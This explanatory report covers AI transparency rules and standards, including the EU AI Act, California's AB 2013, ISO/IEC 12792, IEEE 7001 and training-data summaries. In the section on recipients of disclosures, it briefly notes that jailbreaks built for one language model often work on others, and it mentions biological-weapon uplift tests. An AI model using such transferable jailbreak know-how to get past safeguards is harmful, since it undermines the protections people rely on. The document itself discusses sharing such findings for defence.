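# Transparency standards for AI and the sharing of good practice

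## What AI transparency means and who needs it

Artificial intelligence (AI) transparency is the degree to which people outside a development team can establish facts about an AI system: how the developer built it, what it can do, how testers examined it, what has gone wrong with it, and whether a particular text or image came from it. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) describe transparency as the most widely cited principle in AI ethics and note that there is little agreement about its meaning. Legislators have begun to require it. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the duties to tell people when they are interacting with an AI followed in August 2026.

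### Models, training and tests

Most of these rules concern a *model*, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During *training*, a developer runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through the program, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. *Training compute* is the total amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Lawmakers often use a FLOP figure to decide which models a rule covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, treats such thresholds as often imperfect but necessary.

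An automatic procedure sets a model's weights, so a developer cannot tell what the model can do just by inspecting them. The developer has to find out through *evaluation*, in which testers give the model a set of tasks and score its answers. The score depends on which tasks the testers choose, what tools and time they allow, and whether the model's safeguards are active. An outsider who lacks these details can learn little from the score.

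A *foundation model* is built with large amounts of data and compute and can serve as the base for many applications. European law uses the term *general-purpose AI model* for much the same thing. *Frontier models* are the most capable foundation models at a given time. An AI *system* is the product built around a model, such as a chatbot with its interface, standing instructions and filters. One company often trains the model and another sells the system, so a person may use a foundation model every day without knowing it.

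### Three things under one name

One sentence in the preamble to the AI Act, as published by the Council of the EU, groups very different things under transparency. It covers "appropriate traceability and explainability", people's awareness that they are dealing with an AI system, and information for deployers (the organisations that use a system in their work) about what the system can and cannot do. The sentence draws on ethics guidelines that a Commission-appointed expert group wrote in 2019.

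*Disclosure* is a statement of facts by the developer, such as the information that deployers receive. The facts may concern the training data, the tests and their results, or incidents after release. Smith and colleagues' survey of earlier work covers such facts across a system's life, from the data, computing resources and labour used to build it to its effects on society. Recipients have to take the developer's word for these facts unless someone else can check them.

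*Inspectability* concerns how far outsiders can examine the model itself to find out how it produced an answer. They might read the intermediate text that some models produce before answering, or study the calculations inside. This requires access and skill, but no statement from the developer. A company can therefore allow inspection without disclosing much about its practices, or the reverse. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which discusses a yearly index of company disclosures, calls a model open if anyone can download its weights, and a company transparent if it tells the public a good deal about its practices. Open developers do better in the index on average, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential, are quite opaque. A researcher can examine one of their open models and still not learn how much compute went into it or how the company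 assessed its risks.

The remaining sense is *telling people that they face an AI or its output*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) divide the Act's rules on this between providers, who put a system on the market under their own name, and deployers:

- Providers must design a chatbot so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.
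- Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must give the output machine-readable marks.
- Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial, and likewise AI text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for.
- Deployers must inform people who are exposed to a system that reads emotions or sorts people by bodily features.

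These duties, which aim to reduce impersonation, deception and fraud, took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). A bank customer who is told that she is chatting with an AI learns nothing about the model's training data, its test results or the reasons for its answers, so a company can comply fully with this part of the law while disclosing almost nothing about the model.

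### Four recipients of the same fact

Bommasani and colleagues say a disclosure policy must settle what a developer should reveal and to whom. The possible recipients are the public (including journalists and researchers), business customers who build products on the model, authorities, and other developers. Their needs differ even when the fact is the same. For example, a developer might test whether a new model, with its safeguards off, could guide someone without laboratory training towards a biological weapon, and find that it gives real help.

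The public needs to know that the test took place before release, what it found in plain words, what the developer then did, and how far to trust the result. On the last point, Bommasani and colleagues want clarity about how long and how deeply any outside testers could work with the model, whether the developer paid them, and what they are free to publish. The public version should leave out the test questions and the model's answers, since they could help someone cause the harm the test checks for.

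A company building a study aid for chemistry students on the model has a narrower interest. It wants to know which requests the model will refuse, whether the safeguards still work if the company adapts the model with its own data, and which checks it has to add itself.

An authority has to judge whether the developer has followed the law and whether the model may stay on the market. The developer's own summary of its tests is a weak basis for that, because the developer has a stake in the result. The authority needs the tasks, the transcripts, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model tested, and preferably enough access to repeat the tests.

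Another developer benefits from a description of the test method detailed enough to repeat the test, and from a prompt warning about any way around the safeguards, because weaknesses often carry over between models. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) designed for one language model also worked on many others. But the other developer is also a competitor, so the developer sharing the information will want to leave out how it trained the model.

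A document complete enough for the authority would be dangerous to publish, and removing the dangerous details would leave the authority little to verify. If there are separate public and confidential versions, the public cannot tell whether the two match unless somebody with access to both confirms it.

European law already requires different disclosures for different audiences. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. Companies that integrate the model must receive enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, and the public gets a summary of the content used for training. In the biological example, this article alone would give the authorities the test results on request, business customers a description of the model's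 capabilities, and the public a summary of the training data. It does not require the provider to share anything with other developers. Business customers who think a provider has broken the rules can complain to the Commission, as its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains.

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 end-users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers about how well current transparency practices serve them. The three groups largely agreed on what transparency should achieve, above all accuracy and privacy. However, 28% of end-users said that current practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Respondents also rated the importance of 13 features, from source citations to independent audits, and said whether a tool they used had them. The gap between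 importance and availability was much larger for end-users than for builders.

These figures measure perception, so a user who has never come across a developer's published test report will answer that there is none. That is still a failure, but a different one from not publishing the report. The researchers found most of the policymakers through their own contacts. The builders' group includes both people who develop AI and people who put it into products, so the survey cannot separate business customers from developers. The low figure for end-users is the most reliable part of the result because it comes from the largest group.

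### Standards, laws, codes and commitments

A demand for any of these facts can take four forms, which differ in who writes them, whom they bind and what happens when someone breaches them.

ISO's *Consumers and Standards* defines a *standard* as a document that experts establish by consensus and a recognised body approves, with guidance on the design, use or performance of things such as materials and products. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency's explainer *What are Standards?*, following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The same explainer notes that, because standards depend on consensus, the final text may lack detail or criteria that some participants wanted. A company that departs from a voluntary standard does not have to pay a fine, but it can no longer truthfully claim to follow the standard.

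Several bodies write standards or similar guidance for AI:

- The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose national members nominate the experts who draft its texts, works on AI jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and their shared documents carry both names, as does ISO/IEC 12792, a classification of what AI transparency can cover.
- CEN and CENELEC are European standards organisations whose joint committee, JTC 21, drafts standards for the AI Act.
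- The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is an international professional association that issues technical standards of its own.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency whose voluntary AI Risk Management Framework treats transparency as a key property of trustworthy AI, as *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) notes.

A legislature passes a *law*, which binds everyone within its scope. One example is California's SB 53, on the safety frameworks of large AI developers. For general-purpose models in the EU, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines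 on interpreting the AI Act are not law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A *code of practice* translates legal duties into concrete steps, and companies choose whether to sign it. The code for general-purpose models dates from July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on that code, a signatory may withdraw at any time. Signing mainly gives a company a simpler way to prove that it complies with the AI Act, and enforcement then focuses on whether it follows the code. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

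A *company commitment* is a promise that a developer makes alone or with others, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 summit in Seoul. It binds only those who make it, and a breach mostly harms their reputation. For example, Google was late with the model card (a document on a model's purpose, tests and limits) and the technical report for Gemini 2.5. Stanford HAI recounts that British lawmakers then questioned the delay in light of Google's public promises, but it mentions no penalty.

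The forms can also combine. A *harmonised standard* is one that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to turn legal requirements into technical specifications. The Commission's *General FAQ* on standards explains that once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, authorities must presume that a product which follows it meets the matching legal requirements, unless they can prove otherwise. The standards now in preparation concern high-risk systems, and one of them covers information for users. An international standard does not automatically qualify as a harmonised standard. The Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001, on the management of AI within an organisation, does not match the quality-management duties in the AI Act, and asked for a new European standard.

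### Why the facts stay inside

Each of these instruments faces the same difficulty, which is that the developer knows the most about its model but may lose something by sharing that information. Smith and colleagues list the usual reasons for withholding it: competitive advantage, intellectual property, legal exposure (above all over copyright in training data), privacy and security. Some of these concerns are legitimate. A detailed account of how a safeguard works can help an attacker defeat it, and the AI Act itself protects trade secrets in the documents that providers submit. But outsiders can seldom tell whether a company's reason is legitimate, because the company is withholding the information they would need to judge it.

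Bommasani and colleagues use older industries to show what can happen when companies aren't transparent. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83% while the company called such projections speculative. Both are cases of exposed deception chosen for their lessons, so they cannot show how common such conduct is among AI companies. Outsiders may be worse off with AI in one respect, because they cannot study a model before its release unless the developer gives them access. Epidemiologists were able to link smoking to lung cancer without the tobacco companies' files.

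Disclosure can also benefit companies. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a company with sound, independently verified safety practices could reduce its exposure to lawsuits, and that public comparison would push competitors to improve. This is plausible when every competitor faces the same disclosure demands. When disclosure is voluntary, the company that reveals the most bears the burden alone. Average scores fell in the 2025 index, which found that transparency depended mainly on how much each company cared about it.

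Even a fully candid developer can report only what it knows, and because the technology is so new, it does not know all the risks of its own model. Someone else will have to find some of the facts that the public and the authorities want, which is why Bommasani and colleagues want independent testing alongside disclosure.

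## Formal standards on transparency and how they are made

Customers and developers need to use the same names for facts about an AI system before customers can ask for those facts or compare two developers' answers. The international standard ISO/IEC 12792:2025 supplies these names in a *taxonomy*, a systematic classification of the information that an organisation might give about an AI system. Other standards set levels or requirements, and some of them will have legal effect in Europe.

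### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. The AI Standards Hub, a British database, dates the start of the SC 42 project *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* to 15 February 2022. Experts from national standards bodies then worked on the text for two years. On 15 February 2024, ISO (2024) registered it as a Draft International Standard, the stage at which those bodies vote and comment on a complete draft. Under ISO's rules, a draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the subcommittee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

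A European version went through the process in parallel. The Vienna Agreement between ISO and the European standards body CEN lets both vote on the same text at the same time. The European project started on 23 August 2023, according to *Information technology*, the project record from the German standards body DIN.

The text changed between the two votes. In the table of contents of the earlier draft, ISO's *Information technology* (2024), a clause on how to use the taxonomy is followed directly by one on the concept of transparency. The final version adds a clause between them on constraints on disclosure, which covers the reasons for withholding information. Some of this material may have appeared elsewhere in the earlier draft.

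National bodies voted on the final draft from 2 June to 28 July 2025, according to ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025). CEN approved it without changes on 29 August, and it was published in November, three years and nine months after the project began. The standards bodies of 34 countries then had until May 2026 to adopt EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025 as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2025). This requirement doesn't oblige companies to use the taxonomy.

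### What the taxonomy contains

The taxonomy sorts information into four levels. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and rejects those at the bottom of the list. At each level, it could tell employers different things:

- *Context* covers a system's relation to society, workers, consumers and the environment. The supplier could describe how the software changes the work of recruiters.
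- *System* covers the whole product, including its intended purpose, its limits, the uses that the supplier recommends or rules out, and how the supplier manages risk. The supplier could warn employers not to use the software for jobs that it never tested.
- *Model* covers the internal workings, such as the type of technology, the procedure for building the model, the computing hardware and the correctness of the results.
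- *Dataset* covers where data came from, how someone prepared it, and its known biases. The supplier could reveal that the software learned from the past hiring decisions of a few large firms.

The taxonomy also relates these *information elements* to the people who need them, whom it calls stakeholders. An employer wants to know whether the software suits its situation, while an auditor has to judge whether it meets a set of requirements. Different firms may also hold different parts of the information, since one may provide the data, another the model and a third the finished product.

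For this reason, documentation can be modular. If the applicant software contains an openly released general-purpose model, the supplier can refer to the original developer's account of how the model works. The supplier then writes its own list of recommended and excluded uses for the whole product, and can leave out the developer's list if that list deals with uses unrelated to hiring. This saves work, but the supplier passes on any gaps or errors in the documentation it refers to.

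The standard presents its elements as worth considering in at least some cases, and it gives examples of when disclosure may be inappropriate. Source code may be proprietary, a contract may forbid a company from naming a dataset's funder, and disclosing the pay of the people who labelled the data may intrude on their privacy. An organisation can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each element and decide for itself how much transparency is appropriate in its case.

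The supplier of the applicant software could therefore go through the whole list, decide to keep the origin of its training data secret, and still have used the taxonomy as intended. But a customer who has the list can see what the supplier left out, and can make particular elements binding by writing them into the purchase contract. SC 42 and its European partners meant the taxonomy partly as a basis for more specific standards.

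### Graded levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021, the IEEE's standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, makes transparency something an assessor can measure. It defines levels, from 0 for no transparency up to 5, separately for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For the recruiter who uses the applicant software, the levels would work roughly as follows:

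- *Level 0*: the recruiter gets a ranking and nothing else.
- *Level 1*: a manual explains the general principles of the software and describes how it behaves in example situations.
- *Level 2*: interactive training material lets the recruiter try out such situations.
- *Level 3*: the recruiter can ask the software why it has just ranked an applicant low, and gets a brief answer at once.
- *Level 4*: the recruiter can ask what the software would do in a hypothetical case, for example if the applicant had two more years of experience.
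- *Level 5*: the software explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to what the recruiter needs to know.

An assessor can test a claim to level 3 by asking for an explanation and seeing whether one appears. Checking whether the explanation gives the real reason for the ranking is much harder, and separate standards on explainability address that problem.

Each group has its own scale, so the same product can reach different levels for different groups, and a good result for users doesn't hide a poor one for investigators. For example, if the software answers the recruiter well but keeps no record of its decisions, an investigator looking into a rejected applicant's complaint will learn little.

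IEEE 7001 does not specify which level a hiring system should reach. A designer or buyer can set target levels in advance, and an assessor can later check the finished product against them, so the standard is only as demanding as the targets chosen. It is also narrower than the ISO/IEC taxonomy, which includes matters such as labour practices and environmental effects. However, a supplier that offers no explanation cannot claim level 3 under IEEE 7001, whereas under the taxonomy it could decide that the element did not suit its case.

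### The European drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight

The draft European standards for the AI Act contain requirements, which standards writers mark with the word "shall". For *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, the Act requires automatic records of the system's operation, clear information for deployers, and human oversight. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21, first put these three subjects into a single draft, prEN 18229-1. It expected to open that draft to public comment on 23 January 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

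The committee divided the draft instead. In March 2026 the Serbian standards body's record, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still had transparency and human oversight together as Part 3. By July, Luxembourg's official portal on standards listed three separate parts in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026):

- *Part 1, logging*, went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date.
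- *Part 2, transparency*, was under development in July 2026. It will contain requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.
- *Part 3, human oversight*, is a draft that Germany's standards body published in August 2026. The German enquiry runs until 7 October, as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records.

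Part 1 shows what a binding text on transparency can require. A system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. These logs must help identify situations in which the system presents a risk and let the provider and the deployer monitor how it works. The draft also defines *traceability* in this context as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

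In the hiring case, a rejected applicant might suspect discrimination months later. The logs should then allow an authority to establish whether the employer was using the version the supplier had put on the market, and whether it was using the software for the jobs it was meant for. The supplier has to decide in advance how much traceability is appropriate, based partly on the harm that could result. If the harm is irreversible, the logs must be kept until somebody can identify and attribute it. That period is hard to estimate for discrimination, which people may be able to detect only by comparing many applicants.

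The logging draft relies on other documents that JTC 21 and SC 42 were still writing when the enquiry opened. One is ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached its final draft in June 2026. Another is the European draft on risk management, which was still under development in July. Until these texts are final, a supplier can't be sure exactly what complying with the logging standard will involve.

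### Management systems and zero drafts

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies to organisations rather than products. It requires a company to set a policy for AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks, review how well its measures work, and correct faults. Its list of possible controls includes documentation for users and communication about incidents, but a company may omit a control if it justifies doing so. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard, and ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for those auditors.

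If the supplier of the applicant software held such a certificate, an employer would know that the supplier had a process for deciding what to tell customers, but not what it had decided or whether the software ranked applicants fairly.

CEN and CENELEC held an enquiry until 12 February 2026 on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard. They do not intend it to become a harmonised standard, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). JTC 21 wrote a new quality-management standard, EN 18286, for that purpose at the Commission's request.

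In the United States, NIST has tried to shorten the first stage of developing standards. Under its "zero drafts" pilot, which began in 2025, the agency gathers suggestions from anyone interested, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. One of the first topics was the documentation of AI models and datasets, and NIST released an outline for comment that same year. A zero draft has no formal status, and the standards body can rewrite it.

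The text of ISO/IEC 12792 took two years to be ready for its first formal vote, and a good zero draft might have saved much of that time. Votes, comments and publication took another 21 months, which a zero draft would have shortened only if it had also reduced disagreement among the national bodies.

### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

The Commission requested harmonised standards under the AI Act in May 2023. It assesses whether each draft could be eligible before the public enquiry. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment during the enquiry. The committee then revises the draft, and the standards bodies publish the final version. The standard takes legal effect only when the EU's Official Journal lists it.

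The resulting presumption that a product meets the law, called the presumption of conformity, covers only what is listed in a table at the back of the standard. This table, called Annex Z or Annex ZA, matches the standard's clauses to articles of the law.

If the Official Journal listed the logging standard and the supplier of the applicant software followed it, the supplier could use its compliance as evidence that it met the Act's record-keeping duty. An authority that disagreed would have to prove its case. But this protection would not extend to the information the supplier gives employers or to human oversight, which other standards cover. If no standard were listed, the supplier would still have to keep records, but it would have to decide for itself which events to log and persuade the authority that its choice was sufficient.

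EN 18286, on quality management, shows that the enquiry can stop a weak or disputed text. It was the first draft under the Commission's request to reach public enquiry, and it failed. Too few national bodies voted for it, and their votes also fell short when weighted by population. ETUC reports that the committee received 1,288 comments and called a five-day meeting in London in March 2026 to discuss objections to its proposed changes. The standard was available by July, so the failed vote delayed it only by months.

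### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission originally wanted its AI standards by 30 April 2025. At JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, its representatives blamed much of the delay on a shortage of technical expertise. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" texts.

In the same week, the Commission proposed changing the Act so that the rules for high-risk systems would start to apply once standards and other support were available, or on set final dates at the latest. This could have given the committees, in which many regulated companies take part, some influence over when those companies' duties began.

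The law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to systems for listed uses such as hiring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys.

Suppliers have a reasonable case for the delay. A company that designs its logging system before the standard exists may have to rebuild it if the final text requires something different, and small companies are least able to do the work twice. But the Act always allowed companies to comply without a harmonised standard. Because of the postponement, an applicant rejected by hiring software waits 16 months longer for the legal duties on logging, information for deployers and human oversight to apply.

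The new date leaves little room for further delay. If the logging standard appears on 30 May 2027 as planned, suppliers of hiring software will have about six months to apply it before their duties begin. They will have the benefit of the presumption for less of that time, because it starts only when the Official Journal lists the standard, which happens after publication.

### Who writes the standards and who can read them

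About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the Copenhagen meeting, along with observers from Japan and Canada. Civil society groups also took part, including the consumer organisation ANEC, the trade union confederation ETUC, and the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation. Seventeen organisations have partner or liaison status in JTC 21, which lets them comment on drafts, but the national standards bodies cast the votes. An organisation can also send experts through a national delegation, as the AI safety group SaferAI did.

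Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, argues that companies dominate this work. In *Bias baked in* (2025), it reported that people from companies and consultancies made up more than half of the JTC 21 members it had examined. JTC 21's own 2025 survey asked participants about their interests, experience and available time. Of 195 eligible people, 146 answered, but the committee does not guarantee that the answers are representative. Counting members also doesn't show how much time each can spend on drafting, which is where an employer's support makes the largest difference.

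The group took its concerns about openness to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. On 26 September 2025, she opened an inquiry into the Commission's part in the process, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025). One complaint was that the standards bodies do not have to publish the minutes of their meetings with the Commission, as Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman questions Commission’s lack of transparency* reports. The Commission sent a detailed response in February 2026. In a later letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that this response and the documents she had inspected had clarified several key aspects of the Commission's oversight.

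Defenders of the present arrangement point out that the drafting needs people who have built and tested AI systems, and that most of them work for companies. The Commission's own explanation of the delays supports this, since a committee short of experts can hardly turn engineers away. This is a good reason to let companies take part, but not to withhold from the public whom the experts work for or what the standards bodies discuss with the Commission.

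Cost is a further barrier. ISO sells its 45-page *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) for 181 Swiss francs. Even the draft cost at least €145.40 in Germany, according to the listing for DIN's *Information technology* (2024), and the current draft on human oversight costs at least €105.20. Standards bodies use such sales to finance their work. Drafts are confidential until the public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can then comment without belonging to the national body, but comments may close early in some countries.

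The EU's Court of Justice has weakened the case for charging for texts with legal effect. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*, a 2024 case about toy-safety standards, it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified access to them. The ruling should help people who want to read the AI Act's harmonised standards once the Official Journal lists them. It does not entitle them to free copies of purely voluntary standards, or of drafts they could still influence.

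## Model documentation and training-data summaries

The European standards for high-risk systems are still in preparation, but providers of general-purpose models are already legally required to document their models and publicly describe their training data. California has a similar law on training data. Both laws build on documents that researchers first proposed as voluntary good practice.

### Datasheets and model cards

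In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that dataset creators should answer a fixed list of questions, such as why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and which uses suit it. They borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where manufacturers supply each component with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics and recommended uses.

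Margaret Mitchell and colleagues applied the idea to finished models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their model cards give test results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a high error rate for one group, such as older women.

Model documentation and training-data summaries must be written by someone who knows the model or the data, but many developers trained language models on datasets that nobody had documented. One was BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books. In 2021, years after developers had begun to train well-known models on it, Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent wrote a datasheet for it. They found thousands of duplicates and evidence that the collection breached the copyright restrictions of many books. They could do this because they had access to the data. Companies usually keep the training data of their commercial models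 secret, so outsiders can't write datasheets for that data.

### What providers document under Article 53

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to make disclosures to authorities, business customers and the public, and to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation for authorities and business customers, but must still publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act identifies mainly by training compute.

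The Act lists the documentation's contents in two annexes. According to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, the code of practice builds on these lists. Companies that sign the code's transparency chapter agree to keep the documentation current and supply it to those entitled to it. The law firm adds that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

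The code includes a template, the *Model Documentation Form*. Crosses beside each item show whether it is meant for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models), national authorities, or *downstream providers*, which build AI systems on the model.

Suppose that the supplier of the hiring software builds its product on a general-purpose model. The Act's annexes divide the information as follows:

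- *The supplier and the authorities* can learn the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, size, licence, and input and output formats. They can also learn what type of data the provider used for training, where the data came from, and how the provider filtered it.
- *Only the authorities* can learn how much data there was, how the provider selected it, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases. The same applies to the main design choices in training and to the compute and energy that training took.

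The supplier would have good reason to ask how the provider looked for biases, because a bias in the model could affect how the software ranks applicants. The annexes do not entitle the supplier to an answer, although the provider may volunteer one.

Model providers should give downstream providers information without being asked, but authorities have to request it. According to the *Model Documentation Form*, a request must state its legal basis and purpose and be limited to what is strictly necessary. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. An error in a new model's documentation can therefore go unnoticed until an authority has a reason to ask for it. Signatories keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release, so investigators can see what the provider had written down at the time.

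### The public summary of training content

Providers publish a separate document for the public. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which it describes as a "common minimal baseline". Every provider answers the same questions in the same order, so readers can compare models.

The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) begins with the identity of the provider and the model. The provider then states which types of data it used, such as text or images, and roughly how much of each. A provider that updates its summary has to link to the earlier versions.

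The longest part lists data sources, with separate entries for public datasets, private datasets, data scraped from websites, data from the provider's own users, and *synthetic data*, which is generated by other AI models. Another part covers how the provider processed the data, including what it did to respect copyright holders' opt-outs and remove illegal content.

For scraped data, the provider names its *crawlers*, the programs that visit websites and copy their content. It also gives the collection period and describes what it collected, according to the European Commission's FAQ. It must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, by amount of data taken. For small and medium-sized companies, the figure is 5%, according to the news site PYMNTS. The explanatory notice makes only a recommendation about the remaining domains.

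The rule that providers must list the top tenth of scraped domains, ranked by volume of text, is a compromise between copyright holders and providers. The listed domains may account for most of the scraped text, but the rest remain unnamed, including many of the small sites whose owners are least able to find out by other means whether their text was scraped.

### The Commission's enforcement powers

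The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, in force since 2 August 2026, apply first to new models. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) explains that they extend a year later to models that were already on the market in August 2025. A company that released a model in early 2025 therefore does not risk a fine over a missing training-data summary until August 2027.

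The Commission can request documents, obtain access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If other measures are not enough, it can restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn. Article 101 also allows it to fine providers for breaching Article 53 or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request.

This second ground matters because it penalizes false documentation as well as missing documentation. However, the Commission could be examining a company's documents without the public knowing, because an inquiry can begin with a request that only the provider sees, and confidentiality rules protect the answer.

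### California's twelve categories

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, concerns training data only. It requires developers of *generative AI*, which produces content such as text or images, to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. A law-firm alert on Mondaq lists the twelve categories that the summary must cover, which fall into four groups:

- *Origin*: the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected the data.
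- *Content*: the number of data points, which can be a range, and their types.
- *Rights and privacy*: whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers.
- *Use*: how the datasets serve the system's purpose, how and why the developer cleaned or modified them, when it first used them, and whether it used synthetic data.

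The law doesn't define "high-level summary". *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill first called for "a description" of the data, and that legislators changed the wording to "high-level summary" in response to objections about feasibility and trade secrets. After further lobbying, they also allowed general ranges for the number of data points and limited the bill to generative AI.

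In other respects the Californian law is broader than Article 53. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that it has no threshold for company size and no general exemption for openly released models. The law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones. A small firm that retrains someone else's model and offers it to the public as a chatbot may have to publish a summary. The law exempts purely internal systems, systems solely for security or for operating aircraft in national airspace, and some federal defence systems.

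The law sets no penalties of its own. It would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation.

### One dataset under both laws

An imaginary dataset shows how much the two summaries differ. A large developer scrapes text from 200,000 websites between March 2024 and February 2025, using a crawler called FinchBot. The sites include a small recipe blog and a national newspaper with a huge archive. The developer deletes duplicates and phone numbers, begins training in April 2025, and releases the model in October. The Californian column below contains the kind of general answer that large companies have given in practice.

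| Fact | Entry in the EU template | Entry under AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | FinchBot's name, a description of the sites, and the 20,000 domains that supplied the most text | "Publicly available web pages" |
| Amount | A broad size band for all the text used in training | "Hundreds of millions of pages" |
| Collection period | March 2024 to February 2025 | March 2024 to February 2025 |
| First use in training | Not required | April 2025 |
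| Copyright | How the developer respected opt-outs | "May include material protected by copyright" |
| Personal information | No separate yes-or-no answer | "May include personal information" |
| Cleaning | Measures to remove illegal content | Removal of duplicates and phone numbers, to improve quality and protect privacy |

The newspaper finds its domain in the European list. If it had opted out of crawling before March 2024, it now has a concrete reason to complain, though it still doesn't know which articles the developer copied. The Californian summary gives the newspaper only a statement that could apply to nearly any publisher on the web.

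The recipe blogger doesn't find her site in either summary. The European entry gives the crawler's name and the dates, so she can search her server's records for visits from FinchBot. The records would show whether the crawler copied her pages, but not whether the developer kept them for training.

The Californian entry is more useful to a reader interested in privacy, because the developer has to address personal information directly. It is also the only one that gives the date of first use. The law requires "the sources or owners of the datasets", so a developer could write a much more informative entry by naming the crawler and listing the sites. But nobody has defined the level of detail required, so the developer can reasonably claim that the vague version is sufficient.

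### What companies have filed in California

Shen and colleagues compared the first Californian filings of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's short document refers to public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google's similarly brief statement covers all its generative AI services, from advertising and search to YouTube and the Gemini chatbot. Google acknowledges that the datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every category.

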